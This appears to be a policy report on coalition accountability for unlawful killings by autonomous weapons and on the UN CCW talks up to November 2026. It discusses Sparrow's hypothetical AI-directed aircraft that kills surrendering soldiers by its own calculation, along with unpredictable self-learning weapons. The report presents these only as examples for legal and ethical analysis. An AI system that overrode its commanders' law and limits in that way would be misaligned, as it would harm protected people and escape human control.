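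*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed engineering design. It would turn two states' caveats into a contract that software on both sides checks before either system acts. For selected kinds of engagement, force would require separate clearance from the designated officers' systems, so one compromised component could not authorise it. The limits would be loaded before launch, so they would still apply if the enemy jammed the link. But the worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and lethal autonomous weapons are left to a later paper.

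Allies could start on the exercises now, without any of this software. At a trial like REPMUS, the organisers could give three navies conflicting written rules, connect one navy's radar to another's simulated weapon, and send in twenty drones. The organisers would see whether the officers knew which rule applied and whether anyone disconnected the radar.

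## Who is responsible when a coalition's autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

If a coalition's autonomous weapon kills people in breach of the law of armed conflict, the state whose forces launched it is normally responsible, even when nobody has committed a crime. An ally that supplied the targeting data or the software is responsible only under narrower conditions. NATO as an organisation could be responsible for some strikes, but victims cannot sue it in any international court. Victims may get little even from the state that launched the weapon. In 2015 a Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija killed at least 70 civilians, and in June 2026 the Dutch government still refused to compensate them individually.

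### When is a person guilty?

In the earlier refugee convoy example, one ally's drones misread the column and a second ally's munitions attacked it on the orders of an officer from a third. To convict the officer of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind, not only that the officer caused the deaths (Justice in Conflict, *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, 2025). Crootof's *War torts* (2016) explains that international law and most national legal systems punish only "wilful" violations, meaning those committed intentionally or recklessly. This is especially hard to prove when a machine behaves unpredictably. An officer who carefully checked the evidence and honestly mistook the column for a military one is not guilty, much like the Patriot crew that followed its procedures in 2003 and killed two British airmen.

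Test results could change that. In the earlier example, an hour's search of the ten-kilometre square should produce two wrongful strikes on average, which makes the chance of at least one about 87 per cent. An officer who knew this figure and launched anyway could hardly call the deaths unforeseeable, and a court might well find the launch reckless. But the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent or knowledge that the result will follow "in the ordinary course of events", which its judges have read as virtual certainty. A defence lawyer could argue that 87 per cent is not virtual certainty. An officer who had never seen the figure would be even harder to convict, so the law gives armed forces an incentive to keep test results from the people who use the weapon, unless they are required to share them.

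Command responsibility is a separate basis for guilt. A commander is liable for the crimes of subordinates under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A munition cannot commit a crime, so this rule does not make a commander guilty of whatever it does. The rule could apply to a general who learns that junior officers are launching munitions recklessly and lets them continue. In a coalition, the general may have no power to discipline another country's crew, but can still stop assigning it targets and report the crew to its government.

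### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) argues that the problem is moral as well as legal. He imagines an aircraft directed by artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so because it has calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because it has malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow looks for someone to charge in the pilot's place.

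The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, they cannot predict or control what it does, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for the acts of children who have left home. If the machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's order does not determine what it attacks, and Sparrow thinks it unfair to punish the commander for that choice. An artillery officer, by contrast, accepts the risk that shells will land off target. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer.

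Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to take the blame. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because the enemy and the relatives of the dead are owed at least that. Using the weapon therefore wrongs either its potential victims, if nobody is punished, or the officer who is punished for something beyond their control.

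The argument is strongest for a machine that forms its own aims. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. A munition that matches heat signatures to a target profile is still much closer to an artillery shell than to his aircraft. But he also raises the problem, which coalitions already have, that if a pilot decides to fire because an AI system has wrongly identified an object as hostile, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

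### Replies to Sparrow

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow's position is incoherent because it treats the weapon as making real decisions without being responsible for them. The article attributes those apparent decisions to the people who designed and deployed the weapon. That seems right for current weapons, but it may still be that none of those people was seriously at fault. Sparrow can also reply to the charge of incoherence that child soldiers make real decisions without being fully responsible for them.

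Many armed forces would say that the commander is responsible for the risk. An officer who does not understand a weapon can refuse to launch it or limit it to a smaller area. The officer therefore deserves blame for a reckless launch, even if not for the particular target the weapon selected. Marta Bo, a legal scholar, also disputes that gaps in accountability for mistakes in war are inevitable, whether or not AI causes the mistakes.

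Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Holding that person responsible would be fair because they volunteered, and a general who had signed would have a strong reason to insist on thorough tests. But a criminal court could not imprison the general without proof of a guilty mind. The proposal works better for political and professional consequences, such as dismissal. A coalition would also have to decide which country's general should sign.

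A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation, whatever any individual intended. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that personal accountability is also needed, because punishment deters individuals and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned. Compensation paid by the state does neither very well, although it might give governments a financial reason to take weapons testing more seriously.

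State responsibility also has a gap, because many duties in the law of armed conflict require only what is feasible. A carefully planned attack that kills civilians by mistake may therefore break no rule. Crootof (2016) proposed "war torts", under which a state would have to pay for serious violations by its autonomous weapons even if nobody had acted wilfully. *War Torts* (Crootof 2022) extends the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. Victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside classified software, and having to pay for their weapons' mistakes would give states a reason to reduce them. The obvious obstacle is that the states with the most weapons would have to agree to pay. A rich state might also treat the payments as an acceptable price for careless attacks, which is a good reason to keep criminal penalties as well.

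### The state that fired, the state that supplied data and the state that built the software

The main rules on shared conduct come from articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty.

Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if they disobey orders. An exception covers forces that a state has placed at another state's disposal, but only if they act under the other state's exclusive direction and control. Coalition contingents rarely do, because their governments keep full command and can refuse targets. The state that launched the munitions at the refugees therefore cannot simply shift responsibility to the ally whose officer gave the order, although that ally may be responsible too. The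 firing state also had its own duties to review the weapon and to do everything feasible to verify the target.

The ally whose drones misread the column could be responsible in two ways. If its officers helped plan or decide on the attack, they had to take precautions themselves, and failing to do so would be the ally's own breach. If the ally only passed on data, the rule on aid or assistance applies. It makes a state responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act if the helper knew the circumstances of the act and the act would have been unlawful for the helper too. Lawyers disagree about whether the helper must also have intended to assist the violation.

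This rule would probably not cover an ally that sent bad data in good faith, because the ally did not know that the vehicles were carrying refugees. But if it learned after the first mistake that its software confused refugee trucks with troop carriers, and kept sending the same labels to a weapon that attacked without further checks, it would find it much harder to deny knowledge the next time.

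The state where the software was built usually has the most distant connection to an unlawful attack. A private company's conduct does not normally count as the state's, and a government that approved the sale years earlier would rarely know about a particular attack. The connection would be much closer if its military engineers retrained the software during the operation, as the AUKUS partners did with surveillance drones.

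Suing the manufacturer may not work either. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, some of the victims' families sued the United States and the makers of the ship's combat system. An American appeals court rejected both claims in 1992. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, without accepting legal liability.

If several states broke the law, each is responsible for its own wrongful act. The refugees' home state could bring a claim against any of them, but could not recover more than the total loss. The International Court of Justice might be unable to hear the claim, because it can only judge states that have accepted its jurisdiction. It also declines cases in which it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that is not a party. A claim against the ally that supplied the data could therefore fail because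 the state that fired is not a party to the case.

### Could NATO itself be responsible?

NATO has its own legal personality, so in principle it can be responsible for a wrongful act. Under the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on international organisations, an organisation is responsible for a national contingent's conduct if it has "effective control" over it. A NATO commander's order to strike a particular convoy would be much better evidence of such control than a general mandate from the North Atlantic Council. In 2007, however, the European Court of Human Rights used a looser test, "ultimate authority and control", and attributed the conduct of NATO-led troops in Kosovo to the United Nations.

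A state can still be responsible for conduct that is also attributed to an organisation. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that the same conduct by Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica could be attributed to both the Netherlands and the United Nations.

NATO is also responsible for its own staff. If officers at a NATO headquarters sent an ally's weapon a wrong label from the Maven software, NATO would be partly responsible for the failure. But NATO is not a party to the Geneva Conventions, and its principle of "clear human responsibility" does not establish who would pay compensation. Victims usually have a better chance with a claim against a member state.

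### What went wrong at Hawija

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija where the Islamic State group built car bombs. The warehouses held far more explosives than the planners knew, and a secondary explosion destroyed parts of the surrounding residential area. The Netherlands was part of a voluntary coalition of states under American operational leadership. The public learned only in 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the attack.

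An independent inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), reported in January 2025. Its main conclusion, summarised in an addendum (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija, 2026), was that the intelligence services had missed the explosives. Dutch and American personnel should also have known that people lived in the industrial zone, including families who had fled other areas. The inquiry concluded that the American commander knowingly took a risk by going ahead with limited intelligence and a residential district nearby.

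The Netherlands also took a risk by having neither an officer from its military intelligence service nor a lawyer at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar, although the United States had indicated what staff were needed. The inquiry did find that the Dutch personnel who assessed the strike acted carefully when they moved it from nine in the evening to midnight.

Two Dutch red card holders at the centre, the officers who could refuse a target, told the inquiry that they had made no additional assessment of secondary explosions and did not consider it their job. They relied on the coalition's estimate of collateral damage, and the documents they received did not mention the danger of secondary explosions. But USCENTCOM's declassified *Informal AR 15-6 Investigation Findings and Recommendations* records that the Central Intelligence Agency had agreed with the choice of target but noted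 the potential for collateral damage.

Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025) describes the coalition as relying entirely on trust. The United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) selected targets and passed them to other countries that could not see all the intelligence. The Dutch had a veto but lacked the information to use it well.

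Dutch prosecutors completed their examination in November 2017 and took the case no further. They found that civilian deaths were plausible, but that nobody involved in the Dutch part of the planning or in the attack could have foreseen disproportionate harm. That finding may have been correct, but it did not cover the people who had chosen the target and held most of the intelligence.

### Who paid for Hawija?

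The Dutch government maintains that the strike was lawful and denies liability. After a vote in parliament, it agreed to a €4 million scheme for the region, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025). The money, legally a voluntary donation rather than reparation, went to development projects through two international agencies, although survivors would have preferred individual payments.

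The defence minister apologised in person in Hawija in January 2026, and the government is planning further community projects. But Dagelijksestandaard.nl's *Defensie blijft tegen individuele compensatie Hawija* (2026) reports that in June his successor, Dilan Yeşilgöz, again rejected payments to individuals because they could set a precedent and would be hard to administer fairly. Victims could still turn to the courts, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nota Aanbieding rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025) mentions a then-ongoing lawsuit over the strike.

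### What an autonomous link would add

Autonomy could worsen the problem of relying on an ally's intelligence, which arose at Hawija even though no autonomous weapon was involved. Suppose software had labelled the warehouses as a target and sent the label directly to a Dutch munition already in the air. The Dutch officers would have had no chance to postpone the strike until midnight or to ask what was inside. Any national check would have had to be in the system beforehand, as in the example of three allies defending an air base.

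Investigators would also find it harder to say who should have foreseen the deaths. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes "emergent behaviour", in which the parts of a complex system interact in ways that nobody programmed. One ally's recognition software and another's munition might each pass every national test but fail when connected. Each government could then show that it had been careful with its own part. That defence would be much weaker if the allies had never tested the parts together.

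Software could make investigations easier in one respect, by keeping a good record of planning as it happens. In 2016 and 2022, the Dutch detachment commander gave different accounts of how the Hawija strike was planned, and other officers contradicted the later one. A good record made at the time would be more reliable than memories seven years after the strike.

### What logs, investigations and agreements could repair

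A useful log would include the sensor data, the software's label for the target, the software version and the limits on the attack. It would also record who set those limits, which ally supplied each piece of data, and who could still have stopped the weapon. Warnings should stay attached to the target data as it passes between allies, so that a note about possible collateral damage reaches the officer or software that makes the final check. A loitering munition destroys its memory when it strikes, so it would have to transmit its records before impact. If jamming prevented that, investigators would have only the data from before the link failed.

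Someone must also be able to find the records. The Dutch defence ministry told the Hawija inquiry that video of the site, filmed from the air the morning after the attack, had been overwritten. In March 2025, two months after the inquiry published its report, the video turned up at an air base. According to the ministry's letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a separate commission found no sign of deliberate concealment and attributed the failure to misunderstandings, staff changes and other organisational problems.

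The rules for starting an investigation also matter. Within hours of the strike, the Dutch detachment commander telephoned the ministry to say that civilians might have been killed, but his written report did not mention this. Investigators later cleared him because the practice at the time was to record only established facts. Of the more than 500 such reports they examined, only one mentioned suspected civilian casualties. For autonomous weapons, allies could agree on triggers for an investigation that do not depend on anyone's suspicion, such as an explosion much larger than predicted or an image that does not match the software's label.

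European human rights law already requires states to investigate some killings, even when their troops serve in a coalition. In the 2014 *Jaloud* case, the European Court of Human Rights found that the Netherlands had failed to properly investigate a fatal shooting at a checkpoint in Iraq, where its troops served under British operational control. But the court's rulings do not bind the United States, and a Dutch prosecutor cannot force an American agency to hand over its records.

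Another Dutch strike shows how much a state investigating its own attack can depend on an ally for information. In March 2016 Dutch F-16s bombed a building in Mosul that the coalition had identified as an Islamic State headquarters. It was probably housing, and the attack probably killed seven civilians. Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026), an internal inquiry by the Dutch defence staff, concluded that the building was a lawful target on the information available at the time but not on what is known now. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, had reported the deaths to US Central Command in 2017. The command judged the report not credible and did not tell the Netherlands. The Dutch defence ministry began an inquiry only after journalists published their findings in 2023. The command did not formally answer the investigators' request for information until September 2025,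 and had not answered their follow-up questions by the time the inquiry ended.

The investigators therefore recommended agreements under which coalition partners would tell the Netherlands immediately about any report that a Dutch strike had harmed civilians. The Dutch government is also seeking letters of intent with its usual military partners on issues such as reporting civilian casualties. For shared autonomous systems, these letters could require each ally to preserve its logs and let the other allies' investigators examine every step from sensor to weapon. Intelligence agencies would resist this access, so a small group of investigators with security clearance might have to examine the evidence for all the allies.

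Allies could also agree in advance who pays compensation. Under their 1951 agreement on the status of forces, when a visiting force on duty injures third parties or damages their property, the visiting state normally pays 75 per cent of the compensation and the host country pays 25. If nobody can tell which country's forces caused the damage, the countries concerned share the cost, in principle equally. The agreement does not cover war damage, but if allies adopted a similar arrangement for shared autonomous weapons, victims would not have to wait for governments to agree whose software had failed. An equal split would let a careless ally pay too little, but the others could use the logs to adjust the shares later.

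## What have the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed?

After twelve years of talks in Geneva, governments have agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) and on a non-binding list of "elements" for future rules. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to draft the rules. They have not agreed on whether those rules will be legally binding, or on whether to ban any weapon that the law of armed conflict does not already forbid.

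### A treaty that works by consensus

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The convention contains mostly procedural rules. Its bans and limits are in separate protocols, each of which covers one kind of weapon, such as mines or incendiary bombs, and binds only the states that join it. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people, before armies had begun to use them. That protocol had 111 parties by May 2026.

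As in NATO, one objection is enough to stop a proposal, although a government can stay silent to let through a text it dislikes. This rule gives the major military powers a reason to take part and lets each of them veto any sentence.

Reluctant states tend to object long before the others adopt a protocol, although in theory they could let it pass and then decline to join. They presumably object early because a protocol with a hundred members would become the standard by which everyone judged their weapons, even if they had not joined.

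### From informal meetings to eleven principles

In 2013 the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting on LAWS. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the Fifth Review Conference, one of the large meetings the parties hold about every five years, replaced them with a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works by consensus and, despite its name, is open to every party, and most of those who speak in it are diplomats giving their governments' positions.

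The group's first substantial product was a set of eleven guiding principles. The experts agreed on ten of them in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, the year the parties endorsed the full set. NATO later promised to "align" with them.

The first principle is that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems. People remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, since accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should keep these systems within a responsible chain of human command. Human-machine interaction may take various forms but should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful. States should review the legality of new weapons, assess and reduce risks during design, and guard against hacking, proliferation and theft by terrorists. They should also consider how the technology might help forces comply with the law. Policymakers should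 not describe the machines as if they were human or hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The last principle is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject.

The principles settle little about a loitering munition that searches a ten-kilometre square for an hour. An officer launches it through a chain of command, and a lawyer may have reviewed it. But the principle on interaction leaves open whether choosing the square and the hour is enough "interaction".

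Progress then stalled. The group was supposed to prepare a report for the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, but Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* records that its members could not agree on one. In 2023 the parties gave the group the more concrete task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" could be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that wanted opposite outcomes could work on the same text.

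### What was in the draft

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. He put forward a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on, and the group debated it in 30 days of formal meetings over those three years. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, shows how far members had provisionally converged. It carried the usual condition that no part was agreed until members had agreed on the whole text.

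It describes lethal autonomous weapons systems as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. It also counts if people use it only to damage objects, so the word "lethal" excludes very little.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes the verb "identify" as one of the most debated issues of the September 2025 session, when the draft still had only "select and engage". A weapon must now identify, select and engage to qualify, and each added verb can narrow the category. The owner of a mine that explodes under any sufficient weight could argue that the mine identifies nothing. The American and ICRC definitions, which use only "select" and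 "engage", leave less room for that argument.

The draft's prohibitions mostly restate existing law. States may not direct LAWS at civilians, or use LAWS that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that nobody could use lawfully. One prohibition is more specific to autonomy. It bars the use of LAWS if people cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use", a phrase that ties this prohibition to existing law too. States should also not make, buy or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures.

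For every other autonomous weapon, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase joins the American preference for "judgment" to the "control" that many other states wanted. Unlike most national policies, the draft goes on to list what states should do to ensure it:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- keep the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission;
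- make sure that somebody can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can neutralise itself;
- restrict its use to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

These measures are close to the advance limits that reduced the expected number of wrongful strikes in the earlier calculation. But the draft contains no figures, so a weapon operating for an hour over ten kilometres might comply. Nearly all of the measures are also recommendations, worded with "should". Read literally, the restriction to military objects would have kept these weapons from targeting soldiers, but it was only a recommendation, which is much weaker than a ban.

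Under the draft, states should review the legality of new weapons before using them, and again after modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. The draft encourages states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to security and commercial secrecy. The final part, on accountability, covers training, understandable controls and internal procedures for investigating possible violations.

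### What governments removed in September 2026

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft of the final report dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted it. The following week, at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, the Austrian delegate complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

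In an automatic transcript of that meeting, published as the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, France listed four missing subjects: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's changes to its own mission parameters, technical requirements for testing, and accountability in practice. Panama also found ethical considerations and practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control missing. The United States agreed that the group needed more time on when and how to review modifications.

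Without the first two items on the French list, the agreed elements leave a serious gap on software updates. A state could review a munition once, retrain its target recognition every month, and still claim to follow the agreed elements. The ICRC would reply that existing law already requires a new review, but that is one of the interpretations governments failed to agree on in writing.

The best public account of the final elements is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the conference documents. The table compares its description and the delegates' remarks with the earlier draft.

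| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as LAWS | Identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator's intervention | Much the same, but excludes attacks in which the person planning or executing them sets the specific target and the timing |
| Prohibitions | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully, including those with effects that people cannot anticipate and limit | General rules of humanitarian law; no separate ban on unpredictable weapons |
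| Limits on use | Target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Appropriate limits on scale, target types, duration and area |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgment, which people may exercise "directly or indirectly", in the Italian delegate's words |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation or self-neutralisation | Ability to stop or disable it where feasible |
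| Changes to the weapon | New review after significant modifications; limits on changes by the system itself | Left for later |

The new exclusion sensibly leaves out the drones most common in Ukraine, which finish the approach on their own if the radio link drops after a pilot has marked a vehicle. The pilot has already chosen both the target and the moment of attack. The description still covers a munition that searches an assigned area, because the officer chose only a type of target and left the software to select the particular vehicle.

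American diplomats praised this description and the paragraphs on the human role as major advances. Britain, China, Russia and India also welcomed the report. Their approval is an achievement after the failure of 2021, but it is also a sign that the elements require little of states. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress of the talks but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

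Many governments thought the same of the versions before the final cuts. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, counted 76 states willing to negotiate on the basis of the text, up from 46 at the end of 2025. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. The count does not show how many of them liked the shorter text the group finally adopted.

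### Two tiers, and two ideas of what belongs in the first

Most supporters of a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, under which states ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France told the preparatory meeting that the September report confirmed this approach. Governments that agree on it can still disagree about which weapons to ban.

In the narrower version, the first tier contains weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. These weapons are already unlawful, so the ban would mostly clarify existing law. The second tier covers all other autonomous weapons, which would be subject to limits on targets, area and time, and to some form of human control.

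The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that are unpredictable. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that unpredictable weapons are those whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, either because of their design or because of how they behave in use. In a 2024 speech in Vienna, the ICRC's president gave "opaque machine learning algorithms" as the main worry behind the ban on unpredictable weapons. The ICRC also wants clear restrictions on the design and use of all other autonomous weapons.

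| Weapon | Narrower two-tier approach | ICRC's approach |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Regulate | Regulate |
| A munition that searches for radar transmitters | Regulate | Regulate |
| A gun that selects and fires at approaching soldiers | Regulate, if its users can comply with the law | Ban |
| A drone that keeps learning, so that its operator cannot foresee what it will attack | Ban, if nobody could use it lawfully | Ban |

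The two versions therefore differ most in practice for weapons aimed at soldiers. They may have the same result for unpredictable weapons, provided states agree on how much unpredictability makes a weapon unlawful.

The ICRC has pressed states to adopt these rules by a deadline. In 2023 its president and the UN secretary-general called on states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In June 2026 the ICRC (2026) asked them to strengthen the rolling text and to use the review conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. States had not yet begun to negotiate, so the deadline could clearly not be met. The ICRC president and the secretary-general renewed their appeal in August.

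### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. Its resolutions are recommendations and cannot oblige the CCW's parties to negotiate, but the votes on them since 2023 have shown how isolated the opponents of a treaty are. Austria and 43 co-sponsors introduced the first resolution, according to the ICRC. The votes below are from the First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

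| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | The UN secretary-general should collect governments' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Hold consultations in New York open to all UN members |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | CCW parties should complete the elements with a view to negotiations |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | CCW parties should move to negotiating an instrument |

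The full Assembly adopted the first resolution by 152 votes to 4 on 22 December 2023, and the second by 166 to 3 on 2 December 2024.

Support has stayed roughly level while the resolutions' requests have become firmer, which is better evidence of a growing will to negotiate than a rising vote total would be. The biggest change was that the United States, which voted for the 2023 resolution, voted against those of 2025 and 2026. Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus also opposed the latest one, and China abstained. A vote for a resolution also commits a government to less than a vote for a treaty, because the government can support negotiations and later reject the result.

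### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presiding. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They dropped part of their final declaration for lack of agreement, and could not formally review how the convention was working. They reached a decision on LAWS only after overnight negotiations that ended early on Saturday, 21 November.

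Governments had three main proposals to consider. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, because governments could apply it immediately and revise it as technology changed, without waiting for ratification. It proposed a five-year schedule ending with a report to the next review conference in 2031. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a new, binding protocol quickly. They argued that governments should deal with the remaining disagreements while negotiating instead of repeating the same discussions. A middle option in the conference papers also aimed for a protocol but allowed an extra year to write it.

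| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state proposal | A draft protocol | The parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Option in the conference papers | A draft protocol | The parties' meeting in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal nature | The parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 a year |

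According to 日本時事新聞, the final document requires the Group of Governmental Experts to draw up an instrument by consensus. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The instrument should set out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems and how states can put the law into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

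The parties also endorsed the September elements, which the group can use as a starting point. The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties that November. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The parties also agreed to hire one more full-time employee for the convention's small support unit.

The group took 30 meeting days to agree on elements that left out most of the hard questions, and now has only 20 days to write a complete instrument and recommend its legal status. That recommendation also requires consensus, so in 2028 the United States or Russia could again block a binding protocol, and supporters of a treaty could refuse to endorse a voluntary text.

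### Who objected, and how many did not

JURIST, a legal news service, reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, though the final document names no objectors. The American working paper shows that the US position was mainly about substance. Russia also raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs autonomous technologies. It had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

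On the other side, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states midway through the conference. The headline of its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* calls them all supporters, whereas JURIST describes them as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The difference matters because a government that is open to negotiations may still want a very weak treaty. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for a ban, but the votes in New York make a figure of this size quite believable. Automated Decision Research's larger total of 130 covers every state that has expressed general support in any forum since its monitoring began.

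The majority could force a conference on a new protocol within the CCW, but objectors could still block the protocol there. In September, Panama suggested that states look at Article 8 of the convention, which lets any party propose a protocol and requires a conference if a majority of the parties agrees. Seventy parties had already backed negotiations, more than the 65 needed, although some of them might not support this route. The conference would have to adopt a protocol in the same way as states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus.

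### Was the outcome a step forward?

The Swiss foreign ministry called the new mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". It stressed that states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument, in a release partly reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). According to JURIST, the Swiss side also pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

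The ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it saw a strong signal in the number of states that had supported one. Stop Killer Robots considered the result a disappointing lowest common denominator and objected that it delayed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The two sides are comparing the new mandate with different things. It goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the group must now produce an instrument instead of a list of what one might contain, but it falls far short of what most participants wanted. Switzerland has an obvious interest in defending a compromise that its own ambassador brokered, but its case can also be judged against its position in September, when its delegate said that a mere rollover of the old mandate would not match the urgency of the issue and that Switzerland's objective was a binding instrument.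 The November decision is more than a rollover, but it brings a binding instrument closer only if the objectors change their minds in the next two years.

In den Bosch had warned in a March interview with Reuters, carried by ThePrint, that governments could be "overtaken by technological developments". Two more years is a short time for a disarmament treaty, but drone software can change a lot in that time. In Ukraine, AI targeting spread from small short-range drones to medium-range ones in about a year.

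### Is existing humanitarian law enough?

Nobody in the talks disputes that humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. An army may not use one to attack civilians, whether a person or a sensor picks the target. Russia is right that the law applies, and a treaty that only repeated this would add little.

Governments disagree about what the law requires in particular cases. In the example of the munition that searches for an hour, the duty to verify a target applies, on Sari's reading, to the actual vehicle, so the officer cannot fully meet it at launch. Another lawyer could conclude that the officer did everything feasible by studying the square beforehand. Soldiers in two allied armies could therefore receive opposite advice about the same weapon under the same rule. In their 2023 appeal, the UN and the ICRC said that without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how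 the general rules apply.

The talks are fairly good evidence for that claim. If existing law clearly settled when a software change needs a new legal review, governments could have written the answer into the text in September. They left it for later, and the United States said openly that the question needed more work. The omission makes it hard to argue that the law is already clear, though it does not prove that governments read the law differently, since some may have objected to the wording or wanted to keep a bargaining chip.

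New rules would help only if they were specific. A protocol requiring "appropriate" limits on area and duration would not settle the question for the officer or either lawyer. A rule that someone must have observed the area within a stated time before launch would settle much more, but it would be harder to negotiate and could soon seem too strict or too lax as sensors changed. This is the best argument for the American preference for a text that governments can revise easily, but it concerns the form of new rules and does not show that the existing ones are enough.

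The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require new law, because existing law allows attacks on enemy soldiers. Its practical argument is that a sensor may not recognise a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It also makes a moral argument. JURIST quotes an ICRC expert as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". A defender of the weapons could answer that a shell does not recognise surrender either, and that soldiers at a guard post under infantry attack may have no time to approve each shot. Existing law does not settle this disagreement, so states have to decide whether they want the ban.

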